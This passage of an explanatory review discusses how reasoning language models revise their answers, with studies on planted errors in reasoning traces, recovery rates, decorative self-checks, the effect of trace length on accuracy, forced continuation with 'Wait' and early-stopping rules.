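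The experiment shows that a confidence signal can control backtracking, but Cheng and colleagues caution that models may rely on it less in ordinary runs. Without steering, stated confidence only weakly predicted whether the model would stop at a candidate answer, with a rank correlation of 0.15. Some traces also end with the model writing that it has spent long enough on the problem and will go with its current answer.

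### Revision without any text

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* shows that a model can revise its answer without writing anything. The model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before producing a word. Its developers trained it with a varying number of passes, so an experimenter can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. This method needs no separate probe and is closer to forcing an answer than to probing.

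The experiment used 260 multiple-choice questions, with 30 passes for each and 25 random orders of the options. In one question, the model had to identify what starfish are, given that they aren't fish despite their name. The model first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

As the section on backtracking reported, such reversals occurred in 32% of runs, and those runs were 34% more accurate than the rest. The reversals ended on the correct answer 52% of the time. The 34% is probably a relative gain, because a gain of 34 percentage points would put the other runs below chance. A relative gain would mean the other runs were right about 39% of the time.

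The model's probabilities also took longer to settle when the choice was harder. Settling took 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when those options were obviously unrelated to the question. The probabilities never settled when none of the options was correct.

Ordinary reasoning models have a fixed number of layers, so they can't take extra passes over a single token in this way. But they compute at every token they write, and an internal reversal could happen over a stretch of text that never mentions it. In the tool-calling and conversation tasks, the model may consider both actions and write about only one. Counts of written revisions can therefore miss changes that never reach the text and include rechecks during which nothing inside the model changed.

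## Inserting errors to test whether the model corrects itself

Written revisions and probe readings show how often a model seems to reconsider, but not whether it would catch a real mistake. To test that, experimenters insert an error, an irrelevant passage or a misleading one into the trace and leave the thinking block open so that the model can continue. The recovery rate is the share of continuations that still end in the correct answer.

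### Repaired, ignored or followed

Suppose a model working on the addition problem from the first section has correctly written "47 + 38 = 85", and the experimenter changes the 85 to 75. Three outcomes are then possible.

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired in words | "Wait, 47 + 38 is 85, not 75", and then the rest of the sum | 170 |
| Silently ignored | 85 + 26 = 111 and 111 + 59 = 170, with no remark about the 75 | 170 |
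| Followed | 75 + 26 = 101 and 101 + 59 = 160 | 160 |

The recovery rate counts both repaired and ignored runs, although only a repair in words shows that the model noticed the error. Wrong answers should also be separated, because 160 suggests that the model followed the planted error, while 155 may only mean that the interruption disrupted its reasoning.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) used a judge model to separate correct answers in which the model repaired the error in words, called explicit reflection, from all other correct answers, called implicit reflection. A model that answered correctly without ever using the planted text therefore still counts as having reflected on it. The judge also missed some explicit repairs, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.71 on school mathematics. If it reported 40 explicit repairs among 100 correct answers, 38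 would be real and it would have missed about 15 more, so about a quarter of the 60 "implicit" cases would be mislabelled.

The models tested had no reasoning training, and some were only partway through pre-training. Many still corrected a few planted errors when the word "Wait" followed the faulty text, so a model can have some ability to correct errors before it learns to write long traces.

### Recognising a bad passage and recovering from it

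*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares these two abilities in five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study used four kinds of unhelpful passage and 2,064 questions from AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, ARC Challenge and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| Passage | How they made it |
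|---|---|
| Uninformative | Handwritten rambling with no content, such as "I know the answer to this" |
| Irrelevant | A trace that solves a completely different question |
| Misdirecting | A trace that solves a slightly altered version of the question |
| Incorrect | A trace by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reaches a wrong answer |

In one test, models read a question and a passage and judged whether the passage was useful. Accuracy rose with model size, and large models spotted irrelevant passages almost perfectly. All the models were poor at spotting incorrect passages, which is harder because it requires checking the solution.

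The other test used the passage as the start of the model's own trace. Without a passage, the models solved over 70% of the questions, and every kind of passage lowered that figure. In the worst case accuracy fell by 92%, which would take a model from 75% to 6%. Irrelevant passages were among the most damaging, although models easily recognised them when asked.

Some of this gap comes from how Yang and colleagues worded their prompts. For irrelevant passages, the prompt asked whether the text had solved the given question or a different one, which identifies the flaw to check for. A model gets no such hint while it is reasoning. A general instruction to look out for mistakes hardly helped, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

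Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the passage worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and complete misdirecting passages and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Accuracy on the first two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level. Complete passages often end with a stated final answer, where a model would normally stop, so the added words may help mainly by making it continue.

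Larger models did worse after short irrelevant passages were inserted. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern, and the pattern weakened as the passages got longer.

They also read 60 of the 70-billion-parameter model's runs with short irrelevant passages. Of the 30 that ended correctly, 16 noticed in the trace that they were on the wrong problem, nine solved the right problem only in the reply, and five were lucky guesses. Of the 30 that failed, 28 carried on with the wrong problem. In 29 of the failed runs the model reconsidered at least once, but it was checking its work on the wrong problem. A model can therefore write "wait" many times in a trace without noticing that it is on the wrong problem.

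### Changing one step of the model's own trace

A passage at the start of the trace leaves the model with no work of its own to return to. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, kept the model's trace up to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and usually changed only the last step. They used seven edits:

- two harmless ones, a correct next step by another model and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
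- two kinds of noise, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia
- three misleading ones, a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact and the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic.

They ran this test on nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. The model continued the edited reasoning eight times after each edit. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

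Most models were close to perfect on this measure, whatever the edit. The smallest model was always the weakest, and edits near the start reduced performance the most. The measure is lenient, since a problem on which accuracy falls from 100% to 63% still counts as robust. Accuracy per continuation shows larger differences between models. The table gives it for logic problems with wrong steps inserted 30% of the way through, along with a separate measurement of how much longer the traces became.

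| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five | Extra length after a correct outside step | Extra length after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | 14% | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% | 0% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8% | 91.4% | 9% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 1% | 10% |
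| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 95.9% | 98.2% | 404% | 390% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% | 5% | 14% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 6% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 8% | 16% |

Comparing the two length columns is useful because the same outside model wrote both the wrong and the correct steps. In eight of the nine models, the wrong step lengthened the trace by 3 to 18 points more than the correct one, so these models apparently reacted to the error. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after either step, which looks like a reaction to the interruption itself.

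A judge labelled the 20 sentences after each edit and found the same kind of reaction. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after most edits and least after a correct outside step, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing instead cut the doubt rate to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it introduced no error. After von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the first tenth of a trace, four of five models wrote traces about 60% shorter. They conclude that doubt is a central means of recovery. But the paraphrases also replaced all of the model's own wording up to that point, so the drop in accuracy may come from the shorter traces or the unfamiliar style.

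Adding "Wait" to make models doubt their reasoning had mixed results. On logic problems, adding it after the unrelated opening raised the share of robust problems by 20.5 percentage points at the 10% mark and 6.7 points at the 90% mark. Adding it after a wrong step raised the share by less than one point at any position, perhaps because most models had little room to improve.

The planted errors need checking. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the original number. The supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original. This is correct, so a model that accepts it has not recovered from an error. If many of the generated "errors" are like this one, the recovery rates for wrong steps are too high.

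### Inserting reasoning from another problem

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) kept part of a model's trace, added "Wait. Let me think", and then inserted the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different problem. If the model continues the inserted reasoning, its answer is bound to be wrong. They used 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models in the study had solved in eight runs out of eight.

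On average, 74.9% of runs recovered, compared with 59.1% on a similar set of programming questions. Recovery varied widely between models, with Qwen3-1.7B recovering 98.4% of the time on mathematics and AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best benchmark scores of the 15 models, recovering 33.4% of the time.

These results also help explain why Yang and colleagues found that larger models recovered less, while von Recum and colleagues found that they recovered more. The table shows the recovery rates of three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

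| Share of own trace before the insertion | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 21.0% |
| 20% | 66.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| 60% | 67.0% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 62.0% | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The largest of the three models performs worst when the foreign text comes first and best once it has written 60% of its trace. Larger models may be better at continuing whatever text they have, which would hurt them when that text is only a distraction and help them when it is mostly their own sound work.

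Li and Goyal suspected that models need the opening of their trace, which usually restates the problem. When they kept the first paragraph ahead of text inserted at the start, the 32-billion-parameter model's recovery rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. Some results for later insertions also shifted by around 30 points, even though the text kept there should already have included the opening, so something else may have differed between the two runs.

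Recovery also depends on training. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small models on correct traces from three teachers with similar benchmark scores. Models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than those trained on traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, although none of the traces contained a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 points. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect a habit of continuing the text, and is weak evidence of whether the model can solve the problem.

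### Whether the model uses its own checks

A model can also leave its own text unused, including the sentences in which it checks its work. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this by changing the numbers in a step by 1 to 3 and forcing an answer right after it. They recorded the probability of the answer that the full trace led to, under four conditions:

- a: the step and everything before it are intact
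- b: only the step is altered
- c: only the numbers before the step are altered
- d: both are altered.

Their True-Thinking Score is

score = ½ (|a − b| + |c − d|)

The difference a − b shows whether the answer depends on the step, and c − d shows whether the step can still lead the model to the answer when earlier numbers are wrong. If a, b, c and d are 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.05, the score is ½ (0.01 + 0.15) = 0.08. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative, and count the steps that score 0.005 or lower.

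On the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B fell in that range, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, a smaller Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the numbers in the check turned it into nonsense, but the model's confidence in cot x changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. If a test planted an error in that check, it would measure a perfect recovery rate even if the model never corrected the error.

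A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless, because the model can be forced to answer before the step has had its effect. The sentence that changed the outcome in the base-16 trace would score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened trace, it kept most of its accuracy. The model therefore mostly didn't need the deleted steps to read off the answer, though it may have needed to write them to reach the remaining ones.

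A further experiment used traces with altered numbers followed by a correct self-check, where the model had answered wrongly in every case. Shifting the activations on the check towards those typical of high-scoring steps corrected up to about 51% of these answers. The check contained enough information to fix the error, but the model had not used it before the shift.

### Separating correction from indifference

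Recovery after an inserted error shows that the model can still reach the right answer, but it is evidence of revision only if the error first influenced the model. Experimenters can test this by forcing an answer immediately after the insertion and checking whether it moves to the planted value. They also need a control in which they insert a correct step at the same position, of about the same length and by the same author. A model may treat outside text differently from its own, so without this control, experimenters could mistake the damage done by any outside text for damage done by the error.

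Here are invented results for two models.

| | Model A, harmless edit | Model A, planted error | Model B, harmless edit | Model B, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 92% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Forced answer equals the planted value | 1% | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| Error named in the next sentences | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1% |

Model B has the higher recovery rate (90%), but the error hardly affected its forced answers, so there was almost nothing to correct. It may have already known the answer or silently recomputed the step, and checking its answer with an empty trace would help distinguish the two. In model A, the error swayed the forced answer in 60 − 1 = 59 of every 100 runs, but only 92 − 84 = 8 more runs ended wrong than after the harmless edit. If all eight were among the swayed runs, model A corrected itself in 51 of 59 cases, or 86%. With 100 runs per column, the eight-point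 gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a real study would need several hundred runs per column.

Model A resembles the small model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a planted false claim. An error planted in the middle of a calculation may not have changed the forced answer yet. In that case, the extra length and the doubt rate are better signs that the model reacted.

Li and Goyal's data include a rough version of the harmless edit. They started each model's trace with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning, using problems the model always solved, and all 15 models stayed above 98%. AM-Thinking-32B scored 98.1% with this opening and 16.5% when the opening came from another problem, so inserting text it hadn't written was not enough to cause its failures. Unlike a harmless edit, though, the correct opening also makes progress on the problem.

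The same kind of help achieved little on mathematics problems that the models could rarely or never solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the questions that were hard for all ten models tested. When an inserted passage already contained the correct answer, the models often rejected it and went on to a wrong one. A model that rejects all inserted text would do badly on this test, even though it would do well on a test of recovery from inserted errors.

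## Judging whether longer reasoning improves the answer

A model that can repair a planted error may also benefit from more time to find its own. Published results on this seem to conflict, partly because "longer reasoning" can refer to three different comparisons:

- Across questions: pool the traces from many questions and compare the long ones with the short ones.
- Across rollouts: sample one question many times and compare its long runs with its short ones.
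- Within one trace: stop a trace early, or make it continue, and compare the two answers.

Comparing across questions can give the opposite result from comparing rollouts of the same question. Here are invented results for 100 rollouts of an easy question and 100 of a hard one.

| Question | Short traces | Correct | Long traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 80 | 30% |
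| Both pooled | 100 | 76% | 100 | 43% |

Long traces did better than short ones on both questions, by 5 points on one and 10 on the other. When the two questions were pooled, long traces did 33 points worse, because most of them came from the harder question.

To remove this effect, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* samples 16 traces per question, subtracts the question's average length and average correctness from each trace's values, and correlates the two sets of differences. Other work does not make this adjustment. *ThinknCheck* (2026) sorted a 1-billion-parameter model's outputs into ten groups by length and found that the middle groups were the most accurate, but it warns that length is not the cause, since harder cases produce longer text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a single pattern in which accuracy rises and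 then falls with length, citing both studies that compared sampled traces and studies that forced models to continue.

### Long and short rollouts of the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 responses per question from four open models and compared the accuracy of the shortest response, a random one and the longest. The table averages accuracy over three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, with 30 problems each.

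| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest response beat a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points while using 31% to 48% fewer tokens. The smallest gain, QwQ-32B's, was two problems out of 90. In four of the 16 pairings of model and test set, including GPQA-Diamond, the shortest response did slightly or moderately worse than a random one. The losses from choosing the longest response are larger and more consistent. The study left out responses that hadn't finished within 32,768 tokens, and counting those as wrong would probably have made long traces look worse.

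The shortest response isn't always the most accurate. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ranked ten responses per question by length for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy peaked at the second-shortest response in two of four cases, at the fourth-shortest in one, and at the shortest in one. Accuracy declined for longer responses, which may be partly because the study limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on the MATH dataset averaged over 6,000 tokens, and many had probably hit the limit.

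Marjanović and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 50 traces for each AIME 2024 problem and sorted them into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. With about ten traces per group, chance would often produce such a curve, because if all five groups were equally accurate, the highest-scoring one would be in the middle three 60% of the time. The pattern also remained when they rescaled the lengths within each problem and averaged over all 30, which is stronger evidence. In multiplication, the pattern appeared only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 was always right on smaller numbers and almost always wrong on numbers longer than 12 digits, whatever the length of its trace.

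*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports the same division. Length mattered on questions that a model solved some of the time, and hardly at all on questions that were easy or too hard for it. The paper compared each trace's length with the average for correct traces on that question, which exaggerates the peak in accuracy near that average when few traces are correct. If only two traces are correct, both must lie within one standard deviation of their average, while the wrong traces can lie anywhere.

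These findings don't imply that hard questions need less reasoning. When Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics questions into thirds by success rate, the models wrote up to nearly three times as much on the hardest third as on the easiest. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, correct traces were about as long as wrong ones or slightly longer.

### Length as a symptom

A trace may be long because something went wrong in it. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate even on the same problem. From a reading of some of these responses, it traced the extra length to early mistakes, such as choosing a wrong method, from which the model rarely recovered. This resembles the late backtracking that Rezazadeh and Davoodi found in wrong traces.

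Stopping a long trace early may save tokens without making its answer right, but comparisons between runs support choosing those that finish first. Hassid and colleagues start several runs in parallel, stop the rest once the first one or three finish, and take a majority vote among the finished runs. With the Nemotron model, using only the first run to finish matched the accuracy of ordinary majority voting with up to 40% less compute.

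Hassid and colleagues also tested short traces as training data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, using the shortest, a random or the longest of ten traces for each. Average accuracy on the mathematics sets was 57.9% with the shortest traces, 56.3% with random ones and 56.0% with the longest. Kang and colleagues' models instead learned more from traces with more reflections, but the two experiments varied length in different ways. Kang and colleagues cut the same traces at different points, so their longer versions contained everything in the shorter ones. Hassid and colleagues chose between different runs, and the shortest run is more likely to have gone straight to a good method.

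### How much of a correct trace the model needs

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much could be cut from the end of a trace. They split each correct trace into N steps and forced an answer after each one. If k* is the first step after which the forced answer is correct, the trace's redundancy is

ρ = 1 − k*/N

In the addition trace from the first section, the forced answer is first correct after sentence 6 of 8, so the redundancy ρ is 25%. Zhai and colleagues measured 1,880 correct traces from four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, and in six of the eight combinations of model and test set, the median trace needed only its first step.

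In one extreme case, a problem about the domain of log x², the model needed only the first of its 86 steps. It needed all 45 steps for a base-conversion problem. In every model, redundancy fell as problems got harder. For the 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, it was 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 46% on the hardest.

Because k* can't be less than 1, the measure has no baseline without reasoning, so it credits the first step with any answer the model already knew. The formula also rewards verbosity. A model that needs one step scores 96% if it writes 23 steps but 80% if it writes five. A lucky early guess also counts, even if the next forced answer is wrong, because k* marks the first correct forced answer.

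As a check, Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o mini and asked it for the answer. Redundancy by this measure was only 31% to 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it was 57 to 60 percentage points lower than when the model answered from its own trace. They attribute the gap to the model's familiarity with its own style, but Qwen3 may just as well have been able to produce many of the answers without the trace.

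In a second test, deleting a single step and keeping the rest changed the answer for only 0.9% of steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. The remaining text usually still states the answer, so the test mostly shows that the model can copy it.

The comparison of length and accuracy pools 450 MATH-500 traces per model, three for each of 150 problems, so differences in problem difficulty affect the result. Each tenth of the pool contains 45 traces.

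| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Ninth tenth | Longest tenth | Average words in longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% (third and fourth) | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% (third) | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% (fourth) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100% (second) | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

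Accuracy drops sharply among the longest traces of DeepSeek-R1 and its distillation. Qwen3's accuracy falls from 100% to 69% and then partly recovers, though Zhai and colleagues call its curve essentially flat. They suggest that long traces are a sign of struggle in the R1 models and a matter of style in the other two.

The token limit is another possible explanation. Zhai and colleagues report a cap of 8,192 tokens, but it can't have applied to Qwen3's traces in the same way, because 8,898 words don't fit into that many tokens. If the cap did cut off traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the distillation, some of their longest traces would count as wrong only because they were unfinished.

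Zhai and colleagues also try to prove that training with rewards that ignore length makes endless reasoning optimal. In their model, a problem requires K successful steps, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the reward depends only on reaching K. They conclude that no policy with a finite average length is optimal. This is true only if the model can't tell whether its steps succeeded. A model that can tell could stop at the Kth success, after K/p attempts on average, and would always earn the reward. The improved policy in their proof also stops after K successes, so its average length is finite too. Their argument still supports the weaker claim that such a reward doesn't discourage extra text.

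### Where the correct answer first appears

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, examine the reasoning text instead of forcing answers. Their ratio of the first correct step is the position of the first step that contains the correct answer, divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. On MATH-500, over half the samples from each of three small models had a ratio below 1. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more.

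Any trace that calculates a result on one line and restates it on the next has a ratio below 1, so the size of the ratio is more informative than how often it is below 1. The text after the first correct step may also be necessary. In the addition trace, 170 first appears in sentence 6, for a ratio of 0.75. By then the trace has proposed both 160 and 170, and the model does not find the error and reject 160 until sentence 7.

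Huang and colleagues argue that models implicitly know when to stop. Their evidence is a search that explores several continuations at once and keeps the ones the model gives the highest average probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its responses from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. This shows that the model's more probable paths are shorter and more often right. But the experiment compares different traces, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could have recognised, partway through an ordinary trace, that it was finished.

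Training on such paths shortened ordinary traces. When Huang and colleagues used the search for two of every eight training samples, Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2025 shrank from 18,342 to 10,052 tokens, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%.

### Making the model continue

An experimenter can also lengthen a trace directly. The method became known through s1, a model released in January 2025, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls it budget forcing. When the model is about to write the marker that ends its thinking, the software replaces the marker with "Wait". The model then continues, usually by rechecking its work. The software can repeat this two, four or six times. In the original experiments, accuracy rose with the forced length, at least up to a point.

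As with cutting a trace, the effect on accuracy depends on how many wrong answers the change corrects and how many right ones it spoils. At 80% accuracy, correcting 10% of the wrong answers gains 2 points, and spoiling 2.5% of the right ones cancels that gain. At 95% accuracy, correcting 10% of the wrong answers gains only 0.5 points, so spoiling about 0.5% of the right ones cancels it.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), a later test of the method, reports one setting in which accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as repeated "Wait" prompts increased the average trace from 385 to 1,100 tokens. At 15,980 tokens, accuracy had dropped to 70.3%. If the experiment extended the same traces throughout, the extra reasoning must have turned at least 17 of every 100 answers from correct to incorrect.

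The gain also depends on which word is inserted. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to train a special token to replace "Wait", leaving the model's weights unchanged. On GSM8K, "Wait" raised accuracy by 1.3 points and the trained token raised it by 4.2. A weak result with "Wait" therefore doesn't show that the model can't benefit from continuing.

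Continuing also seems to help traces that ended too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long, distracting inputs shorten a model's reasoning. When the experimenters appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to such traces from a set of olympiad problems, both models gave better answers. They improved more when they continued the trace under a prompt without the long input.

Longer reasoning helps less on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied the reasoning length of 14 models, mostly through their effort or budget settings. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6% on one test when its budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget had cut its reasoning short. It gained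 nothing more at 2,048. The models generate a new trace at each setting instead of extending the old one, so these results can't show which answers further reasoning would have changed.

### What a stopping rule risks

Early exits based on probes can save a large share of tokens, but they also discard any corrections the model would have made later. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) proposes a useful measure of this loss, the share of wrong early exits that the full trace would have corrected.

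Stopping a reasoning trace early can lose little accuracy. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller accepted an intermediate answer and cancelled the rest of the trace on 369 of 768 questions. Average time fell by 34%, and correct answers went from 654 to 652. Of the answers accepted early, 25 were wrong, and continuing would have corrected only two of them. Each cancelled trace exactly matched the beginning of the full trace, so the comparison isolates the effect of stopping. The simple agreement rules that Mo and colleagues replayed lost far more accuracy.

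Continuing to reason can also make an answer worse. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often a model reached a correct answer and then lost it. The rate ranged from 3.1% on a test of detecting false statements to 19.5% for a small Gemma model on GPQA-Diamond. In *ARBOR* (2026), between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a correct solution that the model abandoned for another attempt. Even so, most of the stopping methods compared in *Early Stopping* failed most often by exiting too early.

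Stopping a model when it repeats a number can make its answers much less accurate. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This removed 68% of the words on MATH-500 but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates intermediate results before the final calculation.

It is hard to tell useful checks from empty ones while the model is still writing. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) examined paragraphs that open with a doubt in 1,000 traces by Qwen3-1.7B. When made to stop and answer just before these paragraphs, the model was already right in 42.6% of cases, and in 97% of those the check left the answer unchanged. In the other 57.4%, its answer was still wrong.

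Vitenko then altered the model's activations at paragraph breaks to make it continue the solution instead of doubting. On GSM8K this cut tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points for Qwen3 models of every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. A probe could predict which checks would turn a wrong answer into a right one, with a score of 0.84 where 0.5 is chance. But neither of Vitenko's two methods for keeping the useful checks gave a better trade-off between length and accuracy.
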